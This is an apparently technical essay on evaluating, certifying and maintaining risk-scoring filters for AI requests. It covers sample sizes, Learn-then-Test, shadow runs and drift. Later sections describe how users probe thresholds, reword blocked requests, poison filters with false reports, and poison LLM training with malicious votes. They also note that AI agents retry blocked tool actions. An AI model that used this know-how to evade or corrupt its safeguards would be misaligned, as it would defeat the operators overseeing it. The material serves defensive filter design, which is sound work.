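
With the new weights, overall recall rises by four points, but recall for weapons requests falls from 90% to 40%. If a missed weapons request is as bad as 1,000 wrong blocks and any other miss is as bad as 50, the total loss rises from the equivalent of 14,100 wrong blocks to 21,260. Counting all misses equally when fitting the weights can easily produce this result, because weapons requests make up only 2% of the violations used to fit them.

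Reviewers could also miss the problem, because a random sample of 200 of the 900 newly allowed requests would contain about two of the ten weapons requests. For severe risks, reviewers should read every newly allowed request that has even a moderately raised factor for that risk.

Checking each type separately produces more false alarms. With ten types and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is about 40% if the checks are independent. That is acceptable for a severe risk, since a false alarm only delays the release.

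### How many examples a comparison needs

Chance alone can make one version look much better than another. Mason (2004), in *10-Fold Cross Validation*, split a mail log into ten equal parts and tested new SpamAssassin scores on each part after fitting them to the other nine. Mason's percentages imply 6 to 14 wrong blocks per part, with about 2,100 legitimate messages in each. That is no more variation than chance would produce, but anyone who tested one version on the part with the fewest wrong blocks and an equally good version on the part with the most would have seen a twofold difference.

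Suppose an operator wants to detect a fall in recall from 80% to 75%. By convention, the test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). If each version has its own sample, this takes about 1,094 violating examples per version. Detecting a fall of one point, from 80% to 79%, would take about 25,600 per version.

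Testing both versions on the same examples needs fewer, because an example that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this case. With a and b for the two recalls and r for the correlation between the two versions' results:

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) − 2r√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))] ÷ (a − b)²

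The 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 75%, n is 1,091 if r is 0 (the usual formula for separate samples differs slightly), 548 if r is 0.5, and 221 if r is 0.8. In the replay above, r is about 0.67. Across 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that pairing cut the number of examples required by a median factor of 2.15. Some popular sample-size calculators can lead users to choose too few examples, because they give the number for one of two separate samples, and multiplying that by 1 − r gives about half the correct figure.

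Reviewers in the running example find 88 violations a day, so collecting 1,094 would take nearly two weeks and collecting 221 would take less than three days. But the old filter caught 80 of those 88, which would bias the comparison against the new one. Applying the sampling weights corrects for this but increases the number of examples needed.

Reviewers find too few examples of rare risks to detect a fall in recall from 90% to 80%. That takes about 199 examples per version, and they find about two weapons requests a day, so the operator will need a permanent set of written examples for such risks. A failure on those is a clear warning, but a pass doesn't measure recall on live traffic.

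### Certification with Learn-then-Test

An operator who tries twenty sets of weights and picks the best will tend to pick a lucky one. Learn-then-Test, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, introduced, allows for this. The operator chooses a limit α on an error rate and an acceptable chance δ of being wrong. The method presumes that every candidate exceeds the limit and accepts only those for which fresh labelled data give strong evidence to the contrary. The simplest version divides δ by the number of candidates and tests each at that stricter level. The guarantee is:

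probability that every accepted candidate has an error rate of at most α ≥ 1 − δ

Because this covers all accepted candidates at once, the operator can choose freely among them, even by looking at the same data again.

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) applied the method to filters made of a general language model and written instructions on what to block. They adjusted only the instructions. They used 20% of their examples to write candidate instructions, 60% to certify them and 20% for a final test, with δ set to 10%. From the certified candidates, they chose the one that blocked the fewest harmless inputs.

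With less data, a candidate's miss rate must be further below the limit to be certified. One dataset had 149 attacks for certification. With a limit of 10% and twenty candidates, a candidate could miss at most five of them, or 3.4%. A single candidate tested alone could have missed nine. None of the twenty passed at that limit with either of the two language models tested. Across all datasets, models and limits for attacks on a model's instructions, no candidate passed in 4 of 12 cases.

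A second procedure, CRISP, certified a candidate in all 12. It writes new instructions in response to earlier certification results, which would normally invalidate the guarantee because the candidates would gradually adapt to the certification data. CRISP therefore limits the information the search receives from those data. If a candidate's estimate from the training data holds up, the search receives only that confirmation. Otherwise, it receives a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

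The table gives CRISP's test results on a dataset of attacks hidden in documents:

| Limit on missed attacks | GPT-4o mini: attacks missed | GPT-4o mini: harmless inputs allowed | GPT-5.4 mini: attacks missed | GPT-5.4 mini: harmless inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 58% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 11% | 86% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 20% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

Every certified candidate stayed within its limit in the final test. The team also redrew the data 50 times with GPT-4o mini. At the 20% limit, CRISP certified a candidate in 49 redraws, and all 49 stayed within the limit, with an average miss rate of 9%. At the 30% limit, it certified a candidate in all 50, and all stayed within the limit, with an average of 15%. The method seems cautious, although the redraws are not independent because they came from one pool of examples.

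The guarantee doesn't limit how many harmless inputs the filter blocks. At best, the filter in the table wrongly blocked 11%, which in the running example would be about 110,000 requests a day, though ordinary requests may be easier to judge than these documents. The guarantee holds only for the same language model, and only if the certification examples are a random sample of the kind of traffic the filter will receive. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in attacks or users can invalidate it.

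It also does not cover attackers who try repeatedly. In a separate test, the team reworded each of 30 attacks up to 100 times and counted an attack as successful if any version got through. Instructions from two ordinary optimisers let through 80% of the attacks. Instructions that CRISP had certified at the 10% limit let through at most two of the 30 (7%), but they had also blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

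### Certifying a set of weights

The method applies directly to a risk score, where each candidate is a set of weights and its thresholds. The operator fits the candidates on older reviews, tests them on newer ones, and keeps the current weights if none passes.

The operator can also set several limits at once, such as limits on the miss rate for weapons, the miss rate for everything else, and the false positive rate. For each limit, the test gives a p-value, which is small when there is strong evidence that the candidate meets it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the operator can use the largest of a candidate's p-values. A candidate then passes only if it meets every limit, so a gain on common risks can't make up for a loss on weapons.

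To be certified for a rare risk, a candidate can miss very few examples. For a miss rate of at most 10% for weapons with δ at 10%, a single candidate must catch all of 22 examples, or miss very few of a larger number. If twenty candidates are tested at the stricter level, each must catch all of 51, or miss very few of a larger number. The operator can avoid this increase by ranking the candidates in advance, testing them in that order at the full δ, and stopping at the first failure. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) uses one part of the data to find the candidates with the best trade-offs and another to certify them. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) proves that this approach keeps the guarantee if the two parts don't overlap.

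Random sampling is the hardest condition to meet. Violations from an audit log are mostly ones the old filter caught, so a certificate based on them would apply only to violations of that kind. The operator needs either a random sample of all violations, which is expensive, or a statistical bound that accounts for the sampling weights.

### What replay cannot show

A replay treats the log as fixed, but users react to the filter's decisions. If the new weights block a request that the old ones allowed, the user may give up, complain, reword the request or try again. The log shows only what that user did after getting an answer.

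Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured part of this effect in two public collections of chats. The same language model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so Kireyev could compare how often users sent another message after each. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and traffic with enough data, a refusal made another message 3 to 17 percentage points less likely. The other six showed no clear effect. For one of these, which involved an older GPT-3.5 model, the estimate was that a refusal made another message more likely, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users who retried the refused request. These were refusals by the models themselves, and a filter's block message may affect people differently.

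AI agents also retry blocked requests. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a filter for the actions that agents take with software tools. One small model made 271 blocked attempts at 141 forbidden actions, an average of 1.9 per action. The average fell to 1.4 when the filter explained what was missing. At 1.9 attempts each, the 600 newly blocked requests in the replay would lead to about 1,150 blocks.

Retries also make a miss more likely. If a filter misses 20% of violating requests and each rewording is an independent chance, an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting through at least once.

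### Shadow run, partial release and rollback

A shadow run has the same limitation, because users still get the old filter's decisions. But it tests the whole system on current traffic, so it can reveal faults that never appear in a calculation on stored factors. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of software upgrades for robots, found that shadow runs revealed 40% of all detected regressions, after isolated tests had revealed the rest. Anthropic used a month-long shadow run for Constitutional Classifiers++.

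In Databricks' product, the setting for a shadow run is called Log. If a check fails or times out in this mode, the request goes through silently, but once the operator enforces the filter, the same failure blocks the request. The operator therefore has to count failed checks during the shadow run as future blocks.

Only a partial release can show how users respond. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests giving a new version about 10% of live traffic and returning automatically to the old one if results get worse. The operator should assign whole users rather than single requests. Otherwise, when the new filter blocks a request and the user retries, the retry would go to the old filter nine times in ten. Traffic also changes during the trial, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out, so comparing the two groups over the same hours is better than comparing the new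 filter with last week's figures.

A partial release reveals excessive blocking quickly. A tenth of the traffic in the running example produces about 300 blocks a day, and a jump to 400 would be far outside chance variation. A fall in recall takes much longer to detect. That tenth includes only about 100 violating requests a day, so collecting 1,094 would take 11 days even if reviewers found every one. Running the old weights silently on the same requests allows a paired comparison, which needs fewer violating requests.

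Kireyev notes that such experiments raise an ethical problem, because testing a looser version means deliberately answering risky requests that the existing policy would refuse. For severe risks, the operator can reduce the danger during the trial by blocking any request that either version would block.

Rolling back means restoring the old weights, thresholds and detector versions together, since weights fitted to one detector may be wrong for another. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes keeping two identical systems, one live and one ready, so the switch is immediate. The company AI gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) keeps the last working settings if new ones fail to load. It also shows administrators which version is saved and which is live, so nobody credits an improvement to weights that were never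 in use. A rollback can't undo harmful answers already given, which is a reason to set its conditions before the release and to keep monitoring afterwards.

### Uber's release procedure

Uber's Persona Guardrail checks requests against written lists of what each AI agent may and may not do. Its developers adjust these lists rather than weights, but their release procedure would also work for weights.

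Pal and colleagues first split the examples into a discovery pool, which they use to find improvements, and separate validation pools. They keep related conversations, near-duplicates and variants of one attack campaign in the same pool, and they limit how many examples can come from any one source. Reviewers label live examples with the help of an AI model that doesn't see the filter's decision.

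A program then groups the errors in the discovery pool and proposes changes to a copy of the lists. It cannot change labels, approve its own proposal or alter the live policy. The new version must meet preset limits on three validation pools, which contain clear-cut cases, attacks and live traffic. An independent person reviews it before it enters a shadow run and then a limited release. The same frozen copy goes through every stage, and the previous version stays ready in case the new one performs worse. Sangfor's filter updates must also pass a release review, according to Ming.

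The team tested two rounds of revision on its own benchmark, scoring each version on a different third of the messages:

| Version of the lists | Accuracy | Violating messages allowed | Acceptable messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.9% | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| After one revision | 96.1% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| After two revisions | 96.7% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The first revision was a clear improvement. After the second, accuracy rose slightly, but the false positive rate rose by nearly half. Each third contains only about 335 acceptable messages, so this was an increase from roughly 9 wrong blocks to 13 and could be due to chance. Testing every version on the same final third would have given a fairer comparison. Results also differed between agents, which the averages don't show. After one revision, the filter wrongly blocked 0.8% of acceptable messages for the travel agent and 6.4% for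 the banking agent.

Pal and colleagues report a false positive rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in production across various agents, but they don't say how many reviewed examples these figures are based on.

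## How a filter that learns from its errors drifts

A filter can pass every release test and still get worse, because each test covers one change and small losses add up over many. Drift is any change over time in the traffic, labels, detectors or weights that alters the filter's error rates. Its four main causes need different repairs, and they first appear in different places:

| What changes | Effect | Where it shows first |
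|---|---|---|
| Traffic | New kinds of harm add misses, and new harmless topics add wrong blocks | Random samples of live requests |
| Reviewers' standards or the policy | Error counts change in either direction, and the next update moves the weights to match | New labels for old requests |
| A detector | Lower scores loosen the filter, and higher scores tighten it | New scores for old requests |
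| The weights, through the feedback loop | The filter loosens if the operator corrects only wrong blocks, and tightens if it corrects only misses | A run of updates in one direction |

Unfamiliar traffic can make a filter much less accurate, even without a feedback loop. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one filter model, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 85.3% of a full test set but on only 33.8% of the prompts that did not come from public datasets. The feedback loop can cause drift even when nothing outside the filter changes.

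### A loop that only loosens

If reviewers read only blocked requests, every error they find is a false positive, and every correction loosens the filter. Correct blocks slow this loosening if the operator includes them in the fit, but they aren't direct evidence that a request below the threshold should have been blocked.

A weekly correction might lower every score by 0.1 in log-odds, which raises the odds of a violation needed for a block by only about 10%. After 20 weeks, the scores are 2.0 lower, and the odds needed for a block are e², or about 7.4, times what they were at the start. A threshold of 2%, which is appropriate when missing a violation is 50 times as bad as wrongly blocking a request, has in effect risen to 13%.

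The effect on the running example depends on how the scores are distributed. The table below assumes that they are calibrated log-odds and follow bell curves with the same spread for violating and acceptable requests. Each miss counts as 50 wrong blocks in the loss.

| | Recall | Wrong blocks a day | Precision | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 80% | 2,200 | 27% | 12,200 |
| Loosened by 2.0 | 62% | 350 | 64% | 19,500 |
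| Tightened by 2.0 | 92% | 10,600 | 8% | 14,700 |

Loosening the filter has more than doubled precision and cut wrong blocks by 84%, but misses have risen from 200 to about 380 a day. An operator who looks only at blocks would see only the improvement. The weekly steps would probably shrink as wrong blocks became rarer, but none of them would tighten the filter. Penalising the fit for moving away from last week's weights doesn't prevent this drift, because the reference point moves every week too.

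The filter drifts the other way when an operator changes it only after serious incidents. Each incident is a miss, so each correction tightens the filter, and twenty corrections of 0.1 produce the last row of the table. Anthropic took one such step when it added a classifier after the June 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5. Tightening is easier to notice than loosening because the people it affects complain.

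Some operators will loosen a filter gradually and tighten it after incidents. If the filter loosens by 0.1 a week and operators tighten it by 2.0 after an incident every 20 weeks, it ends each cycle where it began, but on average it is about 1.0 looser than intended.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models that change the data they later learn from. In one of its examples, a bank judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A request filter could similarly change who uses it. If a strict filter drove away half of the people who send violating requests, the base rate would halve and the next refit would lower the constant by about 0.69 (ln 2). The looser filter might then attract those people back.

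The theory describes retraining as a repeated step in which the operator deploys weights, collects the resulting data, and chooses the weights with the lowest average loss on those data. Weights are performatively stable if this step returns the same weights. They are performatively optimal if no other weights would have a lower average loss when each set is measured on the data it would produce if deployed.

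A small example from the paper shows the difference. The probability of an outcome is ½ + μx + εθx, where x is 1 or −1, θ is the model's weight and ε is the strength of the model's influence on the outcome. The model predicts ½ + θx, and the loss is the squared error. Retraining then gives:

new θ = μ + ε × old θ

With a μ of 0.2 and an ε of 0.25, a weight that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and settles at μ ÷ (1 − ε), or 0.267. The optimal weight is μ ÷ (1 − 2ε), or 0.4. Retraining never reaches it because each round treats the latest data as fixed. Weights that have stopped moving are therefore not necessarily good. Under one-sided review, a filter that blocks nothing is stable because reviewers have no blocks to read and so find no errors to correct.

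Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curving upward by at least some minimum amount everywhere), and if a small change in the weights changes the data only slightly. Log-loss alone is not strongly convex, but adding a penalty on moving the weights makes it so, which is another reason to use one. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a single stable model may then not exist, or may be computationally intractable to find. The paper shows that algorithms that learn continuously can still achieve a form of stability if their average loss stays close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

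The 2020 theory assumes that the same weights always produce the same data, so it covers the feedback loop but not outside changes, such as a new detector.

### When a provider changes the detector

Many operators rent their detectors, and the providers warn that scores will change. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide says that the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that custom policies based on its scores may need recalibration. The guide's examples request the "latest" model, so a customer who copies them could get new scores without changing any code. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* gives almost the same warning and adds that its default threshold is the one that worked best on an internal test set. Cloudflare's *Updated attack score model* (2025) told customers to expect some changes in their scores when the company replaced the model behind them to reduce false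 positives.

Before that warning, OpenAI said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that its newly calibrated scores would be significantly more consistent across future models. The two statements are compatible, because "more consistent" still allows some change, but neither page specifies how much. A threshold can easily stay the same when the model changes. In Mistral's documentation, the example settings for both the deprecated 2411 model and its replacement use a threshold of 0.1 for sexual content and self-harm.

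The best evidence of how far scores can move comes from Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates how toxic a text is. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored about 99,000 prompts that other researchers had scored before September 2020. The number above the usual threshold of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic. A filter that used these scores with a fixed threshold would have become much looser without any change to its own weights. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) notes that Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users stay on an old version. The service closes at the end of 2026, after which nobody can use it to rescore texts.

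Wikimedia's service for scoring Wikipedia edits gave tools a way to keep their thresholds current when the model changed. According to Wikimedia's *More better model information and threshold optimizations*, a tool could request the threshold that gives 90% recall instead of storing a raw score. The recall figure comes from the provider's test data, however, so an operator would still have to check it on its own traffic.

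Detectors that read a model's internal signals, like the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also depend on the model. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on such signals, then added random noise to imitate a model update. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, no better than guessing, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The test was probably harsher than a routine update. The paper describes noise of 2% as tiny, but its formula applies that noise separately to each of about 900 numbers, and the changes add up to about 60% of the signal's length. Still, the result shows that a detector can fail completely while its confidence stays high, so an operator needs labelled examples to notice the failure.

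Even an unchanged detector can give different answers on different days. The software around many language models inserts the current date before the user's message. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only this date and found that moving it by one day typically switched 4.3% of benchmark answers between right and wrong. The figure was 6.6% between randomly chosen dates in 2024–2026, but overall accuracy moved by only about two points because the changes mostly cancelled out. The date also affected the verdicts of AI reviewers and whether a monitor of a model's internal signals fired. An operator who uses a language model as a detector or reviewer should hold the date constant or log it. Otherwise, decisions may change when past requests are replayed, for reasons unrelated to the weights.

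### When reviewers change their standards

Reviewers' labels can drift too. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners graded a language model's outputs and wrote criteria for judging them. They redefined some criteria and added others as they read more outputs, which the paper calls criteria drift. Several wanted to go back and change earlier grades. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern but questions whether it reflects better judgement or just a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. For a filter, better judgement would be a reason to relabel old requests under the new standard, while a reaction to particular requests would be a reason to keep the old one.

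The rarity of violations can also make reviewers more or less willing to report them. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) review both effects in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. In one experiment by other researchers, people judged whether dots were blue or purple without learning whether they were right. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. A similar study, *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, found a small effect of the same kind. But when people get feedback, or know that targets are rare, they usually become more reluctant to report a target and miss more of them.

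Lyu and colleagues asked 25 novices, and then medical professionals, to identify abnormal blood cells. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal if they got feedback after each answer. Without feedback, there was little or no change. Novices who had the feedback first stayed reluctant throughout the next set of images, even while half the cells were abnormal again.

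In the running example, about 27 in 100 blocked requests are violations, compared with one in 5,000 allowed requests. Reviewers who know this may overlook misses, the violations that the filter allowed, and the next update will then make the filter too loose. Reviewers who get no feedback may instead widen their idea of a violation. If they came to reject one more acceptable request in 100, the estimated misses just under the threshold would rise from 160 to about 360, and estimated recall would fall from 83% to about 70%. The next update would then tighten the filter, even though the filter had not changed.

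### DriftGuard

A single measure of change can miss the kind of change that matters. In *DriftGuard*, a system for moderating toxic comments, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) track five kinds of change and update the classifier when any of them passes its threshold. In one test, they trained a classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a public collection from news sites, and ran it on comments from 2017. In another, they trained a classifier on a different collection and ran it on DynaHate, which includes hate speech deliberately written to be hard to detect.

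| What the monitor compares with the earlier data | Alarm level | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of all comments | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Share of attacks on people's identity | 0.005 | +0.033 | No labels |
| Classifier's average uncertainty | 0.03 | +0.007 | +0.219 |
| Average predicted probability of toxicity | 0.03 | −0.001 | +0.141 |
| Missed toxic comments as a share of all comments | 0.005 | +0.012 | +0.131 |

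The first row is the global measure, a distance between the frequencies of short character sequences in the two sets. It raised no alarm in either setting, but it came close on DynaHate, so that miss depends on the alarm level the team chose. The miss is clearer on Civil Comments, where the overall wording had changed little and the classifier was about as confident as before, but identity attacks had become more common and more toxic comments were getting through. Only monitors that used labels detected this. In live use, the monitor for misses would depend on reviews of allowed comments.

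Xin and colleagues then updated each classifier with 800 recent examples, chosen in one of two ways. The random set contained equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. The target for the "hard mix" was 35% toxic comments the classifier was likely to miss, 25% identity attacks it was likely to miss, 25% harmless comments it was likely to flag, and 15% comments it was least sure about. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published recall, accuracy and miss figures.

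| Update | Civil Comments: recall | Civil Comments: false positive rate | DynaHate: recall | DynaHate: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 22% | 71.1% | 63% |
| Random examples | 85.0% | 20% | 81.7% | 70% |
| Hard mix | 87.8% | 21% | 85.2% | 71% |

On Civil Comments, the hard mix caught more toxic comments with about the same share of wrong flags, a modest but real improvement. On DynaHate, much of the gain came from flagging more of everything. The team had also set the original classifier's threshold on the old data and the updated classifiers' thresholds on the new data. It didn't test the original classifier with a new threshold, so the benefit of retraining is uncertain. Comparing the two updates is fairer because the team set both thresholds the same way. In that comparison, the hard mix had about three points more recall than the other update, but wrongly flagged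 roughly one more of every 100 harmless comments.

### Safeguards in order of use

An operator should begin with a random sample of allowed traffic, because without it the operator has no regular evidence for tightening the filter. However, the sample is slow to reveal loosening. Under the bell-curve assumption, five weeks of loosening by 0.1 would raise misses from 200 to about 240 a day. Reviewers who read 1,000 requests a day from just under the threshold would find about 70 misses a week instead of 56, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance.

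The next step is a fixed reference set, perhaps a few thousand stored requests from every score band and type of risk. The operator runs each new detector version on the set before switching to it and adjusts the thresholds to match the new scores. Every few months, reviewers relabel part of the set without seeing the earlier labels. A change in scores comes from the detector, and a change in labels comes from the reviewers or the policy. If neither changes but the errors on live requests do, the operator should suspect the traffic or the weights. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar control set for public benchmarks that rely on Perspective. The set becomes outdated, so it can't replace fresh samples, and the operator should never use it to fit weights.

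The operator can then limit how far the weights may move in total from an approved baseline. A total limit of 0.5 in log-odds would have stopped the loop above after five weeks, when the random sample had barely begun to show a problem. A limit on each weekly step would not have stopped it, because every step was small. The total limit should apply to the scores of requests in the reference set as well as to the constant, because several small changes in weights can combine into a large change for one kind of request.

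After that, a person has to approve a new baseline, and approvals can drift too. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer whose updates alternated between lowering recall by 2.5 points while raising the true negative rate by 1.25, and doing the reverse. Each update was acceptable compared with the one before, because the rules allowed one measure to fall by up to 5 points if the other improved. But every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 approved updates would lower each by 12.5 points. In another simulation, comparing updates only with the first version failed because the manufacturer could undo later improvements. The problem was controlled when each update had to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. These simulations assumed a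 constant population, so a filter's operator would have to rerun the old versions on current traffic.

Alarms for each type of risk come last because they rely on labels from the random sample and the reference set. With ten types, weekly checks and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check, the operator can expect about five false alarms a year. For weapons, the alarm has to rely mainly on the written examples kept for rare risks. When that alarm goes off, the operator should suspend any update that loosens the weapons profile until someone has read the requests behind it.

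## How users can game the feedback

Users can also cause drift deliberately. Some probe a filter to find its threshold, and some reword their requests to suit the factors it measures. Neither tactic changes the filter itself. Others send false appeals or reports, hoping the operator will learn from them. This is a form of poisoning, which means putting false examples or labels into the data a filter learns from, and it changes the filter for everyone. Most defences against these tactics also burden honest users.

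### Probing for the threshold

Every decision a filter makes reveals a little about its threshold. If a user could raise and lower a request's score smoothly, each test could halve the range where the threshold might lie, and ten tests would narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale. Real detectors respond less smoothly to changes in wording, so the search is messier, but the user still only needs to see whether the filter allows each request. If the filter also displays the score, the user can see how much each change raised or lowered it.

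Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how Google limits this kind of testing. He recommends giving as little feedback as possible, delaying it, and leaving out detailed error codes and confidence values. He also recommends combining different kinds of detectors, so that an attacker has to get past all of them at once, and limiting how often one account or network address can test the system. These rate limits created a busy black market in fake accounts and network addresses.

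Some of the information that helps people evade a filter would also help honest users. *The War Against Spam*, an early paper on Gmail by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, gives the example of sorting the spam folder by how spam-like each message looks. Users could then find wrongly blocked mail more easily, but spammers regularly test whether their own messages arrive, and they would learn how close those messages had come to getting through.

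Limits on retries involve a similar trade-off. In the earlier example of an attacker who rewords a blocked request, cutting the limit from five tries to two lowers the chance of success from 67% to 36%. But the lower limit also stops a user who needs a third try to explain that the locked router is their own.

### When a known factor loses its value

Suppose 30% of acceptable questions about overdoses mention that the user works in a hospital, while only 3% of violating ones do. The mention then divides the odds of a violation by ten. But anyone can add such a sentence. Once 30% of violating questions contain it too, it no longer helps tell the two groups apart, but a filter with the old weight still divides the odds by ten. A request with a 10% chance of being a violation gets a probability of about 1% and passes if the threshold is 2%. Refitting would remove the weight, but only after reviewers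 had found enough of the violations the filter missed.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study this problem as a game. Their opening example is the number of books in a household, which predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used it to choose pupils, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. In the game, the operator publishes a rule f that accepts (1) or rejects (−1) each person. A person whose true factors are x can then present different factors y, at a cost of c(x, y), and chooses the y with the highest value of:

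f(y) − c(x, y)

People gain 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so they change their factors whenever they lose less than 2 by doing so. The operator wants to classify as many people as possible correctly according to their original factors.

When each factor takes a fixed amount of effort per unit to fake, the best rule weights the factors in proportion to that effort. The labelled examples determine only the threshold, which is stricter than it would be without gaming because some people will fake factors to meet it.

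A small example shows why it matters how easily users can change each factor. Suppose a user making a harmful request loses 0.1 units of net benefit by changing the wording by one unit, and 1 by removing one unit of harmful content, because the answer then becomes less useful. If both factors have a weight of 1, the user can lower the risk score by one point through rewording alone and lose only 0.1. If the weight on wording is reduced to 0.1, the same reduction in the score takes ten units of rewording and the user loses 1, as much as by removing the content, so rewording is no longer the easier option.

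Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change the number of words, but that changing links and phone numbers would be ten times harder, since an advertisement is of little use without them. Their method beat a standard linear classifier once there was a small amount of gaming, even when these assumptions were partly wrong. The researchers calculated how spammers would respond rather than observing real ones, so the test shows how gaming could affect a classifier but not how much gaming to expect.

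A mixture of the two classifiers often gave the best balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming. A mixture is probably right for a request filter too, because many people who send violating requests never study the filter. A factor that is easy to game still catches them, so the operator can reduce its weight without dropping it. Factors that lower the risk score need the most suspicion. Bursztein describes a spammer who put the names of reputable websites in a part of an email that Gmail didn't display.

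The model's reply is probably the closest thing a request filter has to the link in a spam message, because users can easily disguise a request but still want a usable answer. That is a good reason to give weight to a detector that reads the reply. A verified identity and a long account history are also hard to fake, but weighting them heavily counts against newcomers and people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A student with a new account might get a refusal for a question that the filter would allow from a verified researcher.

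When the effort of changing factors follows a more complicated formula, there may be no practical way to calculate the best rule. Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating it closely is NP-hard in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can always find even a rule that no small change would improve. An operator can still use this effort as a rough guide, for instance by asking what a determined user would have to give up to change each factor.

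### Poisoned spam filters

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) describes the classic experiments on poisoning a filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter that learns which words are typical of spam. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains it on all incoming mail, and that the attacker can write some of that mail but can't choose the labels. Every attack message was therefore correctly labelled as spam in the training data. Because the messages were full of ordinary words, the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam.

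With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers expected users to switch off a filter that bad, which would let all the spam in. The attack messages had more influence than their 1% share suggests because they were so long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. An operator therefore has to limit how much a single example can count, as well as how many examples each person can contribute.

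Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower attack, meant to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. Even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 targets.

They tested two defences. One trained the filter with and without each new message and rejected any that made the results on known mail much worse. In a small trial, it caught every message from the broad attack and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the narrow attack, because that attack targeted a future message that was not among the known mail. The other defence recalculated the thresholds after each round of training. It never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the total.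 The poisoning had changed how the messages ranked, and a new threshold can't correct that.

According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced spammer groups try to mislead Gmail's filter by regularly reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say whether any of them changed the filter's decisions. Taylor and colleagues help explain why spammers try this. Parts of Gmail's filter relied heavily on users' reports, but many people rarely or never reported spam, and a large number hardly ever looked in their spam folder. A coordinated minority can supply much of the evidence a filter uses when most honest users don't report.

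Users can also give false feedback to suppress legitimate content. Bursztein mentions a group of users on the forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking. False appeals would loosen a request filter's weights, but users could also tighten them by falsely reporting that the filter had missed harmful requests, perhaps until it blocked questions about a rival company or a political cause.

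### Poisoned feedback in AI systems

Developers also train language models on users' votes for and against the models' answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an ordinary user who votes for false or unsafe answers, and trained small open models on a mixture of these votes and normal ones. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 normal ones, the model chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% with no malicious votes. The result depended much more on the number of malicious votes than on their share. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine quality check would not have revealed the problem.

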